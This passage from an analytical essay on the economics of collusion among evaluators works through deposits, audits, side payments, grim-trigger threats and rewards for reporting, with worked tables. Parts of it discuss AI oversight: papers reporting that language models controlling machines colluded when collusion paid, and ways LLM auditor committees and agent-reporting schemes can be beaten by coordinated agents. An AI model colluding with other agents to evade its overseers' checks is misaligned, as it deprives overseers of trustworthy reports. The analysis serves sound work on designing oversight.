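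Fees also exclude the wrong people when applicants differ in wealth. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, players stay for ten rounds on average, and rich players care a hundredth as much about money as poor ones do. To deter a rich player from defecting for a gain of 1, a fee must exceed 100. A poor player, who expects to earn only 10 in total, would then stay away. A fee, unlike a deposit, doesn't require anyone to judge whether a player misbehaved. This matters in communities without a trusted authority, but the company already makes such judgments when it dismisses evaluators.

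Their own proposal is an identifier that each person can obtain only once per community. An intermediary checks who is applying and certifies one pseudonym, using a cryptographic signature that hides the pseudonym from the intermediary. People may still use ordinary names, but others treat those names with suspicion. In the company's case, such an identifier would restore the full reputation loss of 95 without revealing who A is, but the company would have to trust the intermediary to refuse second applications.

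Players in this model never know in advance when they will leave. Friedman and Resnick note that people who choose when to leave may defect just before they go. They cite a model by Tadelis in which players can sell their names when they leave, which gives them a reason to protect the reputation attached to those names.

### A known last week

Now suppose the company announces the date of its last batch and commits to paying the rent through that week to any evaluator it has not caught. In the weeks before, δ stays at 0.95. We can work out what A does by reasoning backwards from the last week.

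In the last week A has no future income to lose, so it colludes and earns 15, the rent of 5 plus the bribe of 10. With two weeks left, the 15 from the final week is worth 14.25 today. Colluding carries a 0.2 probability of losing it, an expected loss of 2.85. This is less than the bribe, so A colludes, and the position is worth 5 + 10 + 0.8 × 14.25 = 26.4. The more weeks remain, the more the position is worth and the larger the expected loss from colluding.

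With seven weeks left, the position A would carry into the next week is worth 47.9 today, and the expected loss from colluding is 9.6, so A still colludes. With eight weeks left, the figures are 50.7 and 10.1, and A is honest. A is also honest in every earlier week, because the value of its position grows with the time left. A therefore starts colluding when seven weeks remain and continues until the end, unless the company catches it first. The chance that the company catches it during those seven weeks is about 79%.

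A stays honest this late because, if dismissed, it would lose both its remaining rents and the bribes it plans to take in the final weeks. An evaluator that expected to be honest to the end would lose only the rents, and would need 15 more weeks of them ahead for the expected loss to exceed 10.

The deposit must exceed 50 in the last week, when nothing else deters A. If the company collects it only for the last seven weeks, A will be honest in those weeks and can no longer expect bribes from them. This reduces its expected loss with eight weeks left from 10.1 to 5.7, so it colludes in that week instead. The deposit must therefore cover the last 15 weeks, though it can start small. The table assumes that the deposit earns interest, so that it costs an honest evaluator nothing, and that the company returns it after the final audit.

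| Weeks left, including this one | Value of later rents | Deposit must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 51.0 | None needed |
| 15 | 48.7 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 28.7 | 21.3 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 45.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 |

The company could provide the money itself, as a bonus of just over 50 payable after the last audit if A's record is clean. In each earlier week it would need to pay a premium of only about 2.5, held back until after that week's audit. The premium and the discounted value of next week's position (0.95 × 50 = 47.5) add up to 50. The package is worth about 50 on the first day, however many weeks it covers. *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016), a short online summary of Becker and Stigler's paper, describes a two-period pay scheme of this kind and adds that the government can recover its cost through entrance fees. If A pays an entrance fee of 50, the arrangement amounts to a deposit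 of 50 that earns interest of 2.5 a week and is returned at the end.

Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, call what a worker loses on dismissal the worker's trust fund, and show that pay which rises with age is not a perfect substitute for a bond posted at the start. Paying evaluators more only in later years would leave the company open to collusion in the early weeks. If it had no planned end date but paid the rent only from week 21, the rents at stake in week one would be worth about 36. The expected loss from colluding would be about 7, too little to deter a bribe of 10. A deposit of just over 14 on the first day would make up the difference.

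### When the rent depends on what clients expect

This calculation depends on the company's commitment to pay the rent in the last seven weeks, even though it could work out that A is colluding. Suppose instead that A sells each week's report to a different client, and clients pay the extra 5 only if they expect an honest report. The last client knows that A has nothing left to lose and pays no premium. A therefore has no rent at stake in the week before, so it colludes then too, and that week's client pays no premium either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier week, so A colludes from the first week, whether there are ten weeks or ten thousand. A could still lose future bribes by colluding, but that expected loss never exceeds about 7.9, which is less than the bribe on offer.

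Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, start from a case of this unravelling, Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox. A monopolist faces a series of possible rivals. If a rival enters, sharing the market gives the monopolist 0 and fighting costs it 1. It earns more than 1 if the rival stays out. The monopolist's only reason to fight an early entrant is to frighten off later ones. It therefore has no reason to fight the last rival, which enters regardless, so fighting the one before is pointless too. By backward induction, every rival enters and the monopolist never fights.

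A single round of this game also has a Nash equilibrium in which the monopolist threatens to fight and the rival stays out. This is an equilibrium because, as long as the rival stays out, the monopolist's payoff is the same whether or not it plans to fight. Kreps and Wilson reject it because the monopolist would not carry out the threat if the rival entered.

Their solution is to make the rivals slightly unsure whether the monopolist is a type that enjoys fighting. An ordinary monopolist then has a reputation to protect, because the first time it gives way, every later rival learns that it is ordinary and enters. Suppose a rival gains ½ if the monopolist gives way and loses ½ if it fights, and the rivals initially believe there is a 10% chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting. In the equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson describe, no rival enters until three are left. If the initial chance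 is 1%, entry begins when six are left, and at 0.1% it begins when nine are left. In these examples, each tenfold reduction in the initial chance makes entry begin only three rounds earlier, however long the series is.

If clients think an evaluator might be incorruptible, an ordinary evaluator has the same reason to imitate that type as the ordinary firm has in Mailath and Samuelson's example. It would lose its premium after one exposed false report, so it takes bribes only near the end.

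Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, prove a version in which both sides act in every round. The second player assigns a small probability q to the first being able to play only *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. In an illustrative case, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.5 and the cooperator loses 1.

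If the first player ever departs from tit-for-tat, both players know that it is an ordinary player, and by backward induction they earn nothing for the rest of the game. A departure therefore earns the first player at most 1.5 in total. The second player can cooperate until the first defects and then defect for good. If n rounds remain and the second player cooperated in the previous round, this plan earns it at least qn − 1, which is large in a long game even when q is small. An ordinary first player that imitates tit-for-tat gets almost as much as the second player does, so it prefers imitation as long as enough rounds remain.

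With q = 10%, the formula guarantees that the ordinary player imitates tit-for-tat while more than 72 rounds remain. Neither player defects while more than 73 remain, at least in equilibria where no change would help one player without hurting the other. These bounds are the same for a game of 100 rounds and one of 10,000. They are also very loose. If the first player were certain to play tit-for-tat, the formula would allow defection in the last ten rounds, although the second player should defect only in the last one.

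Experimental evidence supports the idea. Kreps and colleagues wrote their paper partly because people in experiments often cooperate for a while in games with a known end. Andreoni and Miller later tested the model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well.

The result depends on what the doubt is about, however. Kreps and colleagues find that both players defect throughout if only one of them might be of a type that enjoys mutual cooperation and everyone knows that the other is ordinary. If each side might be such a type, long cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows that, by choosing the right unusual type, however small its probability, a theorist can support almost any outcome in which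 each player gets more than the others could force it down to. Slight doubt can favour honesty, but an overseer could not rely on this without knowing which doubts its evaluators and clients have.

In both 1982 models, everyone can also see what the players did in earlier rounds. But the company catches only one false report in five, so a corrupt evaluator can often take a bribe and keep its good reputation. Neither model removes the problem in the final rounds, so the company still needs a deposit or a fine for those rounds.

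Hiding the end date may be easier. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. If A knows only that each week has a one-in-twenty chance of being the last, it faces the same calculation every week, including the actual last one, and its expected loss is always 19.

The table lists what the company needs to deter a bribe of 10 in each case except the tie. Unless a row has different values, p = 0.2, r = 5 and δ = 0.95.

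| Case | Does reputation suffice? | Immediate cost needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting relationship, end date unknown | Yes | None |
| Shorter relationship, δ = 0.9 | No | Above 1, or a fine above 5 |
| One-time evaluator, δ = 0 | No | Above 10, or a fine above 50 |
| No detection, p = 0 | No | Above 10, and certain; no fine works |
| New identity free and trusted at once | No | Above 10, or a deposit above 50 for each identity |
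| Known last week, committed overseer | Until seven weeks remain | A deposit over the last 15 weeks, rising to above 50 |
| Known last week, rent depends on clients' expectations | No, in any week | Above 10 every week, or a fine above 50 |
| The same, with the right kind of slight doubt | For most of a long game | A fine or deposit for the final rounds |
| Tie, g = 0 and p = 0 | Nothing to deter, but honesty is not strictly better | Any positive amount |

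## Strict dominance compared with honest equilibrium

In the tie described earlier, A's chance of being caught depended on what B did. The same is often true when there is a bribe. If the evaluators disagree, the company has a reason to investigate, but if both pass a bad batch, only a check that relies on neither of them can expose the false reports.

"Honesty is an equilibrium" means that evaluator A does best to be honest if evaluator B is honest. "Collusion is strictly dominated" means that A does better to be honest whatever B does. The first claim can be true when the second is false. Papers on several recent oversight designs prove the first claim but only state the second.

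### When detection depends on the partner

Suppose the supplier pays each evaluator 10 only if the company accepts the batch. If the evaluators disagree, the company inspects the batch and has a 0.5 probability of catching the evaluator who passed it. If both pass it, an independent audit exposes them with probability a. The company dismisses anyone it catches and never blames an honest evaluator. With r = 5 and δ = 0.95, the reputation loss L is 95. The table gives A's payoff compared with reporting honestly.

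| | B colludes | B reports honestly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A colludes | 10 − 95a | −47.5 |
| A reports honestly | 0 | 0 |

A lone colluder gets no bribe and has an expected loss of 0.5 × 95 = 47.5. Joint colluders each get 10 and have an expected loss of 95a.

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium needs only the right-hand column, which contains neither a nor the bribe. The proof therefore holds even if the company never audits a batch that both evaluators pass, and however much the supplier offers, which makes it a weak result about collusion.

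Collusion happens in the left-hand column. At an audit probability of a = 0.05, joint collusion is worth 10 − 4.75 = 5.25 to each evaluator, so "both collude" is also an equilibrium, and both evaluators prefer it to honesty. Collusion becomes strictly dominated only when 95a exceeds 10, so a must be above 2/19, or about 0.105.

| Audit probability a | Immediate cost c | Both collude | A colludes alone | Status of collusion |
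| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | −47.5 | An equilibrium, alongside honesty |
| 0.05 | 0 | 5.25 | −47.5 | An equilibrium, alongside honesty |
| 2/19 | 0 | 0 | −47.5 | Weakly dominated, still an equilibrium |
| 0.15 | 0 | −4.25 | −47.5 | Strictly dominated |
| 0.05 | 6 | −0.75 | −53.5 | Strictly dominated |

The last row shows the alternative to more auditing, which is an immediate cost for colluding. At a = 0.05, a cost of 6 is enough because it exceeds the 5.25 that joint colluders would otherwise gain. The cost has to fall on colluders whether or not the company catches them. A fine of 12 has an expected cost of 6 for a lone colluder but only 0.6 for joint colluders, so the fine would have to exceed 105 to outweigh their gain. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) describes tests of a similar remedy, a deposit, on language models that control groups of machines. Without a deposit, collusion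 strictly dominated honesty and every model always colluded. The rate of collusion fell as the deposit grew.

The honest equilibrium at a = 0.05 offers some protection. A risks 47.5 to gain 5.25, so it should collude only if it is at least 90% sure that B will too. Two strangers who cannot communicate will rarely be that sure, but the company is worried about evaluators who have made an agreement, and they may well be.

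### The worst case over the partner's behaviour

Write g(s) for A's gain from colluding when B takes action s, and p(s) for the chance that the company then catches A. As long as honesty always pays A the same, collusion is strictly dominated by honesty if

g(s) − c − p(s)L < 0 for every s.

An honest equilibrium requires this only when s is "B reports honestly". For strict dominance, it is also not enough for the condition to hold on average over B's possible actions. Suppose the company finds that it caught 20% of past false reports. It multiplies 0.2 by 95 to get 19 and concludes that a bribe of 10 is too small to tempt anyone. But if one in three of those reports came from a lone colluder and the rest from joint colluders, the 20% could be an average of 0.5 for lone colluders and 0.05 for joint ones. An evaluator with a willing partner then has only a 0.05 chance of being caught. The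 deterrence condition from the earlier sections is therefore safe only if p is the detection probability for joint collusion.

The penalty must also not depend on what other evaluators choose to do after A has acted. Gromb and Martimort, in *The Organization of Delegated Expertise*, conclude that an expert should earn a reward when either the facts or other experts confirm the recommendation. These two kinds of confirmation are very different for deterring collusion, because colluding experts can confirm each other's recommendations.

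*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a committee to vet "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools for AI models. Auditors put down a stake and vote on whether a skill is safe, and each vote counts in proportion to the auditor's reputation. Those who vote with the result earn a reward, and those who vote against it lose part of their stake. Shen and colleagues state that truthful voting strictly dominates false voting, even when a developer offers a bribe smaller than the penalty. But their payoff table has only two players, the developer and one auditor, and they assume that the other 19 auditors vote truthfully, so they haven't worked out the payoffs when other auditors vote falsely.

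We can fill in the left-hand column with figures from their simulation, which rewards auditors for voting with the result and penalizes them for voting against it. If the others approve a malicious skill, an auditor with full reputation earns 0.56 for a false vote and loses 1.12 for a truthful one. If a later re-audit overturns the approval, each auditor who approved the skill loses 1.12, and those who voted against it share 40% of the forfeited money. A lone dissenter in a committee of five would receive about 1.79. Leaving aside bribes and changes in reputation, a truthful vote earns more than a false one only if the chance of a reversal, which corresponds to *a* in the company's table, exceeds about 58%.

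Shen and colleagues state that they assume an honest majority of voting power, and their conclusion about a single auditor follows under that assumption. They also simulate committees in which 20% to 40% of the auditors collude. Their argument does not cover a majority that agrees to approve a malicious skill, because the penalties would then fall on the honest auditors.

The same reversal can occur in a scheme for auditing the reasoning of language models. In a worked example from *TRUST* (2025), a correct vote earns 6 and an incorrect vote has a 50% chance of incurring a penalty of 8. An honest auditor who errs 30% of the time gains 3 per item on average, while a malicious one loses 4. But *TRUST* (2026), which sets out the same penalty rule, defines an incorrect vote as one that disagrees with the consensus. If malicious auditors formed the consensus in yes-or-no votes, each would earn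 6 per item, and the honest auditor would lose 1 on average. The original figures show that honesty is profitable when the other auditors are honest.

*Proof of Useful Attestation* (2026), a blockchain design, lists six ways to cheat and argues that honest conduct dominates each of them under standard settings. For one of the six, a form of contradictory voting, it makes an exception for outside coordination gains that exceed the penalty. A bribe larger than the penalty would fall under this exception. The argument also covers only the six listed strategies, whereas an equilibrium proof must cover every way a single player might depart from honesty.

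### Pay that does not depend on other evaluators

In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) found a setting in which dominance takes fewer resources to achieve than an honest equilibrium, even though dominance has to hold in more cases. They study *peer prediction*, which pays evaluators according to how their reports compare with one another's. Their running example is a class whose students grade each other's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but anyone can see at a glance how long it is. If every student grades by length, their grades agree and they all collect the reward.

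Gao and colleagues prove that no mechanism based only on students' reports can guarantee that truthful grading is the equilibrium that pays every student the most, unless the designer already knows how the students' information is distributed. They propose paying students a constant amount for grading most essays. With a fixed probability, a teaching assistant also grades the essay, and the student's pay then depends on agreement with the assistant. Honesty can be a dominant strategy because no student's pay depends on what other students do.

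To illustrate the difference, suppose grades are pass or fail, a match adds 1 to the student's payoff, and the effort of careful grading subtracts 0.06. Any two careful grades agree 80% of the time, including when one is the assistant's. A grade based on length agrees with a careful grade half the time and with another grade based on length every time.

| Goal | Pay for unchecked essays | Share of essays the assistant must check |
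| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful grading is an equilibrium | Depends on agreement between students | None |
| Careful grading pays everyone more than grading by length | Depends on agreement between students | More than 52% |
| Careful grading is strictly dominant | Constant | More than 20% |

With no checks, a student who grades carefully when the others do gets 0.8 − 0.06 = 0.74, compared with 0.5 for grading by length. But if all the students grade by length, each gets 1, so the assistant's checks have to offset that higher payoff as well as the cost of effort. With constant pay, the checks have to offset only the cost of effort, 0.06, and each check gives a careful student an expected advantage of 0.3.

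Gao and colleagues show that, under some conditions on the reward rules, the same ordering holds for every peer-prediction mechanism they knew of that works without prior knowledge of the students' information. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that the theorem assumes much of its conclusion, because it applies to mechanisms under which everyone is already better off using the low-effort signal when effort is free and there are no checks. The paper concedes that low-effort signals exist in many real settings, so the criticism of peer prediction may still be strong. Gao and colleagues also cite mixed experimental results, with people reporting truthfully in several experiments and colluding on uninformative reports in one.

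In the company's table, unlike in the essay example, honesty pays A the same whatever B does. Making joint collusion unattractive therefore requires the same audit probability as making it strictly dominated, 2/19. If the company also paid its evaluators a bonus for agreeing, joint colluders would be certain to get it and an honest evaluator with a corrupt partner would lose it, so the audit probability would have to be higher.

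### Rewarding the evaluator who refuses

The company can also make collusion dominated by raising A's payoff for honesty when B colludes. At a = 0.05, any expected reward above 5.25 for refusing is enough. If the company pays the reward only when an inspection proves A right, which happens half the time, the reward must exceed 10.5.

*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to a client who pays two cloud providers to run the same computation and compares their answers. Each provider posts a deposit. If the answers differ, a trusted third party repeats the computation, and an honest provider receives the cheat's deposit, less the third party's fee. If the answers match, the client accepts them without checking further.

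Suppose the client pays each provider 20, the computation costs a provider 10, the third party charges 50 and the deposit is 70. If the other provider is honest, honesty earns 10 and cheating loses 70. If the other sends a wrong answer they agreed on, joining in earns 20 and honesty earns 20 − 10 + 70 − 50 = 30. Honesty is better in both cases, and would be for any deposit above 60, which is the cost of the computation plus the third party's fee. So honesty can be strictly dominant even when nobody checks matching answers. Dong and colleagues state only that honesty is the unique equilibrium, although their payoffs support the stronger claim of strict dominance.

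This analysis assumes that no money comes from outside. If a rival offered each provider 10 for the wrong answer, joining in would earn 30 as well, and the deposit would have to rise above 70.

The two providers can also write a contract with each other. In the version that Dong and colleagues analyse, the provider that proposes collusion pays the other a bribe, and each posts a second deposit, which it forfeits to the other if it does not send the agreed answer. With a bribe of 4 and second deposits of 97, the proposer earns 16 if both send the agreed answer and loses 71 if it alone does not. Once both have signed, sending the wrong answer strictly dominates honesty for each of them, even though the client's contract has not changed.

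Dong and colleagues respond with a third contract, which offers immunity and a reward to the first provider to report the plan. In the example, the provider who accepted the bribe earns 24 by staying silent and 34 by reporting the plan while appearing to follow it. The proposer would lose 74 if reported, so it never proposes collusion. But this honesty is only an equilibrium, because it depends on the proposer expecting the other provider to report. If the proposer expected silence, it would prefer the 16 from collusion to the 10 from honesty.

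### Promises and threats about later weeks

The company's table also leaves out B's possible effect on A's future. It describes a reduced game that covers a single week and uses a fixed number, 95, for everything A could lose afterwards. That is accurate if only the company decides A's future, but B may also be there next week.

When a = 0.2, joint collusion leaves A worse off by 9 and is strictly dominated in the table. But if B promises to pay A 10 next week for colluding today, whether or not the company catches them, the promise is worth 9.5 today and A gains 0.5 by colluding. A threat can have the same effect. If B will falsely accuse A of corruption unless A colludes, and the accusation gives A a 20% chance of losing its position, A loses 19 on average by staying honest and only 9 by colluding.

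A strategy in the repeated game can make B's behaviour next week depend on what A does now, and strict dominance has to hold against every such strategy. Let K be the most that B can do, in present value, to tilt A's future in favour of collusion. The condition then becomes

c + pL > g + K,

where p is again the detection probability for joint collusion. In the example, B's influence over A's future must be worth less than 9. The company can reduce K by giving A a new partner each week who never learns what A did before.

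Future values in a repeated game depend on the players' own strategies. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* restates Dilip Abreu's condition for a collusive agreement to enforce itself. The gain from betraying the others must not exceed the difference between two future values, both of which depend on what the others do next. Xing and Brian likewise find that honest scoring is strictly dominant at a single conference but can give way to reciprocal inflation when the same reviewers expect to meet again.

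However, B would have little reason to make the promise in the example. At a = 0.2, B also loses 9 by colluding, and it would have to give A 10 on top of that. Strict dominance holds whatever B's motives are, so it is robust but very hard to satisfy. An overseer willing to assume that evaluators follow their own interests can instead check whether A and B jointly gain from colluding.

### Side payments and the group condition

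Suppose A still earns a rent of 5 a week but B earns only 1, so B's reputation loss is 19. The supplier offers each of them 10, and the audit probability is 0.15.

| | A, well paid | B, poorly paid | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reputation loss L | 95 | 19 | 114 |
| Bribe | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Expected loss at a = 0.15 | 14.25 | 2.85 | 17.1 |
| Net gain from joint collusion | −4.25 | 7.15 | 2.9 |

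Without side payments, one well-paid evaluator is enough to prevent collusion, because A refuses and the company rejects the batch unless both evaluators sign. But B gains more from collusion than A loses, so B can pay A to join. A payment of 5.5 leaves A ahead by 1.25 and B by 1.65, so collusion is no longer strictly dominated for A.

When evaluators can pay each other, the company has to compare totals. It deters the group if the sum of the members' expected losses and immediate costs exceeds the sum of their gains:

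Σ(cᵢ + aLᵢ) > Σgᵢ.

Here the audit probability must exceed 20/114, or about 0.175, whereas 2/19 was enough to deter A alone. The company could instead keep a at 0.15 and raise the rents by a total of just over 1 a week. Which evaluator gets the rise doesn't affect the group condition. If collusion already leaves each evaluator worse off separately, the group condition also holds, because transfers between the members add no money.

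The supplier belongs to the group too. If acceptance is worth 40 to it, it can offer more than a bribe of 10. At a = 0.2, A's expected loss is 19 and B's is 3.8, so the supplier could pay them 20 and 4 and still keep 16. To deter all three, the company must set a above 0.35, so that A and B's combined expected loss, 114a, exceeds 40. The relevant gain is the value of the false report to everyone who benefits from it, which may be much larger than any bribe the company has heard about.

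von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018), in *Sweet Lemons*, give an example in which no fixed scale of pay can prevent a bribe. A company wants to open a branch at whichever of two sites is suitable, and it relies on reports from a manager and a supervisor who both know the answer. The manager gains 10 if the company chooses the wrong site. When site 1 is suitable, the company can prevent a bribe only if the two of them together earn over 10 more for reporting site 1 than for reporting site 2. When site 2 is suitable, they must earn over 10 more for reporting site 2. No pay scale based on the reports alone can satisfy both requirements. An independent audit avoids the problem, because its penalties depend on which report is true.

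The group condition assumes that colluders know what each of them could gain or lose. Von Negenborn and Pollrich show that an overseer can prevent collusion by removing that knowledge. In their remedy, the company draws one of three pay contracts at random and tells only the supervisor which one applies. Suppose site 1 is suitable and the manager wants to report site 2.

| Contract drawn | Change in manager's pay from the false report | Change in supervisor's pay | Does the supervisor accept a bribe between 0 and 11? |
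| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Second | +22 | −11 | No |
| Third | −22 | +11 | Yes |

The supervisor refuses a small bribe in the one case where the false report would raise the manager's pay. Including the 10 the manager gets from the wrong site, the manager gains 10 minus the bribe under the first contract and loses 12 plus the bribe under the third, so the manager loses money on average by offering it. A bribe above 11 persuades the supervisor in all three cases, but the manager's pay then changes by zero on average, so the manager spends more than 11 to gain 10.

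Keeping A's pay secret from B would not protect the software company in the same way. B could offer A 5 and lose nothing if A refused. In von Negenborn and Pollrich's scheme, the hidden draw also changes the manager's pay, so the supervisor's acceptance is bad news for the manager. The scheme works only if the supervisor cannot prove to the manager which contract it holds. If it could, the two could strike a profitable bargain in the first two cases.

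## How repeated play can also sustain collusion

Reviewers who promise each other inflated scores have a reason to keep the promise only if they expect to deal with each other again. Each can then withhold the next favour if the other did not return the last one. Future rents sustain honest reporting through the same mechanism.

### Grim trigger and the folk theorem

In the first section's example, a reviewer gains 10 from receiving an inflated score and loses 2 by writing one, so each gets 8 a round if both inflate and 0 if both are honest. Suppose both follow a *grim trigger* strategy, in which each inflates until the other reviews honestly, then reviews honestly forever. Continuing to inflate is worth 8/(1−δ), while a reviewer who switches to honesty gets 10 once and nothing afterwards. Inflating is at least as good whenever δ is 0.2 or more, so even a one-in-four chance of meeting again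 is enough to sustain collusion.

The threat is credible because mutual honesty is an equilibrium of the single round, so neither reviewer gains by being the only one to abandon the punishment. James Friedman used such threats in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). Patient players can use them to sustain any outcome that gives each player more than some equilibrium of the single round does.

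The *folk theorem*, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone published it, covers a wider range of outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin prove a version for players who discount the future. For any average payoffs that the players could reach by mixing outcomes of the stage game, some subgame-perfect equilibrium yields those payoffs if the players are patient enough and each gets strictly more than its minmax payoff. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest that the others can force on it when it responds as well as possible. With three or more players, the theorem also requires enough variety in the payoffs for the group to reward punishers without rewarding the culprit.

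Each reviewer's minmax payoff is 0. Patient reviewers can therefore sustain 8 each by always inflating, 4 each by inflating every other round, or an unequal arrangement that gives one of them about 8.7 and the other 4.7. They can also review honestly forever. The theorem does not determine which of these outcomes will occur, so a proof that patience supports an honest equilibrium does not rule out collusive ones.

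### Penal codes

In *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, Abreu (1988) showed how to describe punishments with a short list of paths. A *simple penal code* consists of an agreed path of play and one punishment path for each player. If a player departs from the current path, even during a punishment, that player's punishment path starts from the beginning. An *optimal* penal code gives each offender the worst payoff that any equilibrium allows, so if it cannot sustain an outcome, no other credible threat can.

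Suppose the reviewers' code requires a betrayer to write one inflated review without getting one in return, after which both go back to trading favours. The betrayer gains 2 now but gets −2 instead of 8 in the next round, a loss of 10δ after discounting. Betrayal is worthwhile only if δ is below 0.2, the same threshold as under grim trigger. Above 0.2, the betrayer also accepts the punishment, because refusing delays the return to 8 a round.

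This milder punishment has an advantage over grim trigger when colluders can talk after a betrayal. Under grim trigger, both reviewers would earn 0 forever when they could forgive each other and earn 8, so they may never carry out the threat. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, find that in many games the ability to renegotiate strictly limits the cooperation that players can sustain. Renegotiation does not help the conference organiser here, because the victim earns 10 during the milder punishment instead of 8 and so does not want to waive it.

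### The price of a betrayal

The supplier pays each of the company's two evaluators directly, so if independent audits are too rare to meet the threshold in the previous section, joint collusion is an equilibrium of a single week even without such threats. The threats begin to matter when the company offers a reward for betrayal.

Suppose each evaluator comes out 4 ahead in every week of joint collusion, after subtracting the expected loss from audits. This is the surplus s. The company offers a reward w to an evaluator who reports the other, and lets the one who reports keep its position. If A reports B, A gets w now but gives up s in every later week, because B will not collude with it again. Those later weeks are worth δs + δ²s + … today, so the reward breaks the agreement only if

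w > δs/(1−δ).

With s = 4 and δ = 0.95, the reward must exceed 76, which is more than 15 weeks of reputation rent. This assumes that A has already collected the current week's surplus. If reporting also meant giving up that surplus, the reward would have to exceed 80.

| δ | Expected loss of rent for an evaluator who colludes once (p = 0.2, r = 5) | Reward needed to break an agreement worth 4 a week |
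| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 76 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 396 |

Both columns contain the factor δ/(1−δ), so a company that lengthens the relationship to make reputation matter more also increases the loss from betraying a colluding partner by the same proportion.

Audits that sometimes end the partnership lower the required reward. If they end it in 5% of weeks and the surplus stays at 4, A discounts each future week of collusion by 0.95 × 0.95 instead of 0.95, and the reward falls to about 37. If B can retaliate by getting A dismissed, A also loses its future rents, and the required reward rises to more than 76 + 95 = 171. The company's promise to protect A's position is then worth more to A than a reward of 76.

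Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, warn that rewarding AI agents for reporting collusion may not work, because future collusion may be worth more than a single payment and colluders may punish whoever reports. They add that agents might take turns reporting each other to collect the rewards.

This last possibility puts an upper limit on the reward. If dismissal is the only penalty, B loses 95 when A reports it. With a reward above 95, two honest evaluators could profit by staging a case and sharing the money, so the company must choose a reward between 76 and 95. This range exists only if s is smaller than r. If the surplus were 6, the company would need a reward above 114 to break the agreement, and would also have to fine the accused more than 19 to avoid paying for staged cases.

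### Does reporting always win?

*Breaking the Secret* makes a much stronger claim for reporting rewards. In its scheme, every agent pledges a deposit, and an agent that reports collusion receives the other colluders' deposits. The paper states that if each deposit is at least half the honest profit available from all the tasks, reporting strictly dominates colluding and "sustained collusion cannot occur".

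The proof treats the whole interaction as one game. It compares the reporter's reward with the profit from colluding over a fixed set of tasks, with no later rounds. Suppose instead that ten agents share 100 new tasks every round, each worth a profit of 1. An honest agent earns 10 a round. Two colluders who take all the tasks earn 50 each, and the paper's rule requires a deposit of 50.

With a deposit of 60, an agent in a single game gets 60 by reporting and 50 by colluding. If the rounds continue with δ = 0.95, reporting is worth 250 (60 now plus 190 from later honest work), while continued collusion is worth 1,000. Grim trigger then makes mutual collusion an equilibrium, so a deposit of 60 no longer rules it out. The deposit would have to exceed 810, which is the 50 from colluding now plus 760, the discounted value of the extra 40 a round that the reporter gives up later.

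| Colluders | Profit of each per round | Deposit must exceed, single game | Deposit must exceed, repeated game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 810 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 238 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 52.5 |

Larger groups are easier to break up because the reporter collects more deposits and each member has less to lose. A deposit of 60 would break up a group of five colluders even in repeated play, but a group of two would keep colluding. The rule also leaves out what colluders save by skipping work, although an earlier formula in the paper includes it.

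A second theorem in *Breaking the Secret* covers colluders who make each other post collateral. It requires the reward to exceed that collateral plus the loss from abandoning collusion. This is the right condition over a long horizon, where the loss is δs/(1−δ), but the paper assumes the reward satisfies it and does not show that its deposits are large enough.

The scheme also uses cryptography to hide who reported, so the other colluders cannot target the reporter for revenge. But if only A and B knew about the collusion, B can work out that A reported it. The company could keep B in doubt by presenting the case as the result of a random audit, provided it runs enough real audits.

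A reward can also account for retaliation by paying out only when retaliation happens. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee for pricing algorithms, which guarantees the revenue of the first seller to undercut a collusive price, but only if the others then punish it by cutting their prices. Sellers race to undercut because they expect this guarantee, and prices should become competitive without anyone having to pay it out. The company cannot easily copy this rule, because B punishes A by refusing to collude, which looks exactly like honest work.

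### Changing partners

The company can instead make A's future earnings depend less on B. Suppose A and B work together again next week with probability 0.1, and the company never reunites a pair it has separated. If later partners never hear that A betrayed B, the betrayal does not affect what A earns with them. A therefore discounts each further week with B by a factor of 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 instead of 0.95, and the required reward falls from 76 to 0.095 × 4/0.905, or about 0.42.

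If the company draws A's partner at random from ten candidates every week, the required reward is higher, because A may meet B again months later and B may still hold a grudge. They work together one week in ten on average, so A loses a tenth of 76, or 7.6, and the reward must exceed that.

The difference matters more for reviewers who trade favours. With δ = 0.95 and permanent separation, their effective discount factor is 0.095, below the threshold of 0.2, so reciprocal inflation collapses without any reward. With random draws from ten partners, a reviewer who betrays a partner saves 2 now but loses a tenth of 152, or 15.2, in future payoffs, so reviewers keep inflating whenever they meet. Random draws alone would stop them only if the pool had more than 76 possible partners.

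The supplier's bribe remains when partners change. If every new partner is also willing to take it, collusion still pays each week, so the company needs both the reward and the partner changes.

### Punishment by a whole community

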